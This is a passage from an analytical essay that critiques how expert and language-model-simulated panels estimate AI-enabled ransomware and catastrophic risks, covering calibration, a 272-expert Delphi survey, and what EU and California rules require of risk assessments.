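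One expert's estimate was only a third of the baseline. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert overlooked the baseline in the briefing. The expert may instead have considered the baseline too high, in which case the estimate mixed an opinion about ransomware today with an opinion about AI. Another expert gave the same answer for every task, from the easiest to the hardest. This expert may have thought that the factor doesn't depend on the AI's skill, or may have been tired late in a long questionnaire.

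Such answers matter because the simulation uses each expert equally often, with no performance weighting, so each person supplies about a ninth of the runs. The experts practiced with some simple calibration exercises, but the account of the elicitation mentions no seed questions. Cooke designed his test for quantities, and several of the factors are quantities, so an analyst could have asked the panel to predict figures from security reports due out within weeks. Even ten such questions could have shown that an expert's ranges were far too narrow.

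Because the true answers weren't known, Murray and colleagues compared the experts with each other. They reasoned that an expert whose best guess is far from the group's average should be less sure of that guess and give a wider range. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of her ranges and the distance of her best guesses from the average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They take this as a sign that some experts adjust their uncertainty well and others may not.

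This measures how closely experts agree with the consensus rather than how well calibrated they are. Suppose eight experts estimate that there are about 50 criminal groups, and the ninth correctly estimates 200 because she has seen police files that list them. If all nine give narrow ranges, she gets a bad score and the other eight get good ones. Murray and colleagues likewise warn that all the experts might be far from the true value, and they advise against using the exact results of their study for decisions.

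### Language models as experts

For the other eight attack models, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the effects of AI. They had it play five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst, and one human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

They also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware model to compare it with the nine humans. The panel's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the increase in total risk that the humans expected from AI was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's estimate.

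In two of the nine scenarios, the results implied that attacks were less harmful with the AI of October 2025 than with no AI. This was partly because the simulated experts expected unreliable tools to hinder the attackers. But part of the apparent reduction in risk came from the experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's and so lowered the average loss, as in the invented example.

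Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels much more thoroughly. (Mario Fritz also worked on the cyber study.) They first used questions with known answers. A panel of five simulated experts saw various AI systems' success rates on a cybersecurity test and estimated the rate for one system whose result was hidden. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 across three tests, and the average error was about five percentage points. Predicting the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

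These estimates are good, but the stated ranges were much worse. The ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test, and Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat them as calibrated confidence intervals. Lorenz and Fritz do call the estimates well calibrated, meaning that predicted success rates were close to observed ones on average. A risk model also needs the ranges, because the simulation draws from them.

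The task was also easier than risk modeling, where experts have to judge the effects of AI more capable than any they have seen. A panel that knows how a dozen similar systems performed can place the hidden one between them. On one of the tests, the largest error was for a hidden system that performed better than any the panel had seen.

Lorenz and Fritz then compared simulated panels with three groups of human experts, and the results depended on the question:

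| Human study | Where the simulated panels agreed | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier study of AI and malware | GPT-5.1 was within 5 percentage points of one human panel on average | The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points |
| The ransomware study | Probabilities | Numbers of attackers and attempts |
| Ice sheets and sea level | General pattern of growing uncertainty | Medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the humans' |

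A high correlation with human experts would not show that a language model is well calibrated, even if it held everywhere. Suppose experts give four events chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and a model gives them 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The correlation is perfect, yet the two disagree by 30 percentage points on every event. A model that matched the experts exactly would share their calibration, which is unknown. The model may also have learned from the same reports and articles as the experts, so it could easily repeat their mistakes.

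Five simulated experts are also much less varied than five people. In the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by 0.5 after seeing a summary of each other's arguments. The same character played by two different models still differed by 4.4 points. An analyst who treated the final spread as a measure of the panel's uncertainty would be badly overconfident. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using first-round answers and disagreement between models instead.

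An analyst can, however, question simulated panels again at almost no cost. Both models gave ransom estimates below the baseline because, according to their reasoning, four of the five simulated experts in each panel had multiplied the share of victims who pay (30%) by the average payment ($550,000). The briefing listed both figures, but the question was only about the payment. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Testing questions this way helps analysts find ambiguous wording before they ask busy people. But an analyst who rewrites only the questions on which the model disagrees with humans will make the two look more alike than they are.

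### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. It covered 24 types of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once assuming that current practices continue, and once assuming that governments and organizations take cost-effective precautions.

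The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the five risks ranked most severe, leaving out the one with the lowest average.

| Risk | Current practices | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

With current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%. Even with precautions, none fell below 5%.

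"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An expert could therefore give cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die, so it would be wrong to report the result as a 20% chance of a million deaths.

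Some experts may also have given every level a few points because it was on the form, which could help explain why even risks near the bottom of the severity ranking were given a 5% chance of catastrophe. A few high estimates can also raise the average. If nine experts out of ten say 1% and the tenth says 50%, the average is 5.9%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the averages don't show how widely opinions varied.

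Readers also can't combine the risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap and a single AI-assisted attack could count under several of them. If 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The survey didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring that it is high.

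Saeri and colleagues say the probabilities may be less well calibrated because the participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy. Worried experts may also have been more likely to take part. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, which may worry them more than they worry other people. This kind of selection can raise the average, as it did with the founders. The researchers had no data on the experts who didn't take part, so they couldn't measure the effect of this selection.

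The later rounds can't correct any of this. They help when an expert has misunderstood a definition, but the form already contained each expert's earlier answers, so keeping the same number took no effort. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues state that the percentages summarize expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Yet they also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk frameworks and calls for urgent action. That argument works only if the 10% is roughly right. They say in support that the estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but the true figure could then still be 1%. (Even 1% might justify action, depending on the cost.) The study is stronger evidence about which dangers these specialists take most seriously, although the order of the top five means little because their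 scores differed by only 0.05 on the five-point severity scale.

### Looking for a right answer

Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on how much damage even past ransomware attacks did, which makes it hard to check an expert's damage estimate against later losses. Incident records also rarely show whether the attackers used AI. Criminals who work without AI provide the baseline for measuring its effect, but analysts will find them harder and harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect that the only way to measure AI's contribution may eventually be to recruit people and compare how well they do with and without it.

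Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before such trials take place. This would be a real test of the experts, since the results wouldn't exist yet. Each trial would test only one part of a model, though. An expert could correctly predict how much AI helps a volunteer with a technical task and still be wrong about how many criminals will attempt an attack. Murray and colleagues also suggest monitoring security firms' data for large changes that a model predicts. But AI, defences and criminal habits all change at once, so a rise in attacks could have several causes.

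There is even less data for checking estimates of the risk of biological attacks. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is weak. If a given kind of attack had not happened in 30 years, and its risk was constant, we could rule out a yearly probability above about 10% with 95% confidence, but we could not distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

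Some researchers therefore split the question in two. According to Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti has estimated how much more likely a terrorist-caused epidemic would become if AI raised the share of science students with the necessary laboratory skills by ten percentage points. A trial could show whether AI has had an effect of that size. Estimating the resulting risk of an epidemic would still require judgement, but readers would know which part of the estimate was based on evidence.

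### What regulators ask for

Measure 3.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on companies that sign the code to model and estimate systemic risks from their most advanced models, using "state of the art" methods. These risks include AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Jackson and colleagues point out that the measure doesn't define these methods and that researchers don't agree on what they are. A company could therefore plausibly claim to meet the standard with a panel of nine equally weighted experts and no seed questions, since the leading published example uses that design.

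A California law requires developers of the most advanced AI to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Numerical thresholds like these are easier to enforce than a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", but the result of an assessment can depend almost entirely on the width of the experts' ranges. In the invented example, the expert's best guesses stay the same, but the chance of losing over $1 billion in a year is about 1 in 600,000 with the ranges she stated, 1 in 600 with the corrected ranges, and 1 in 30 with correlated errors.

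The shape of the distribution matters just as much this far from the best guess. Murray and colleagues fit distributions with a fixed maximum to quantities such as damage, so their simulation can't produce a loss above a certain size. They acknowledge that their method probably understates total harm when rare, extreme losses account for much of it, and recommend modelling those losses separately.
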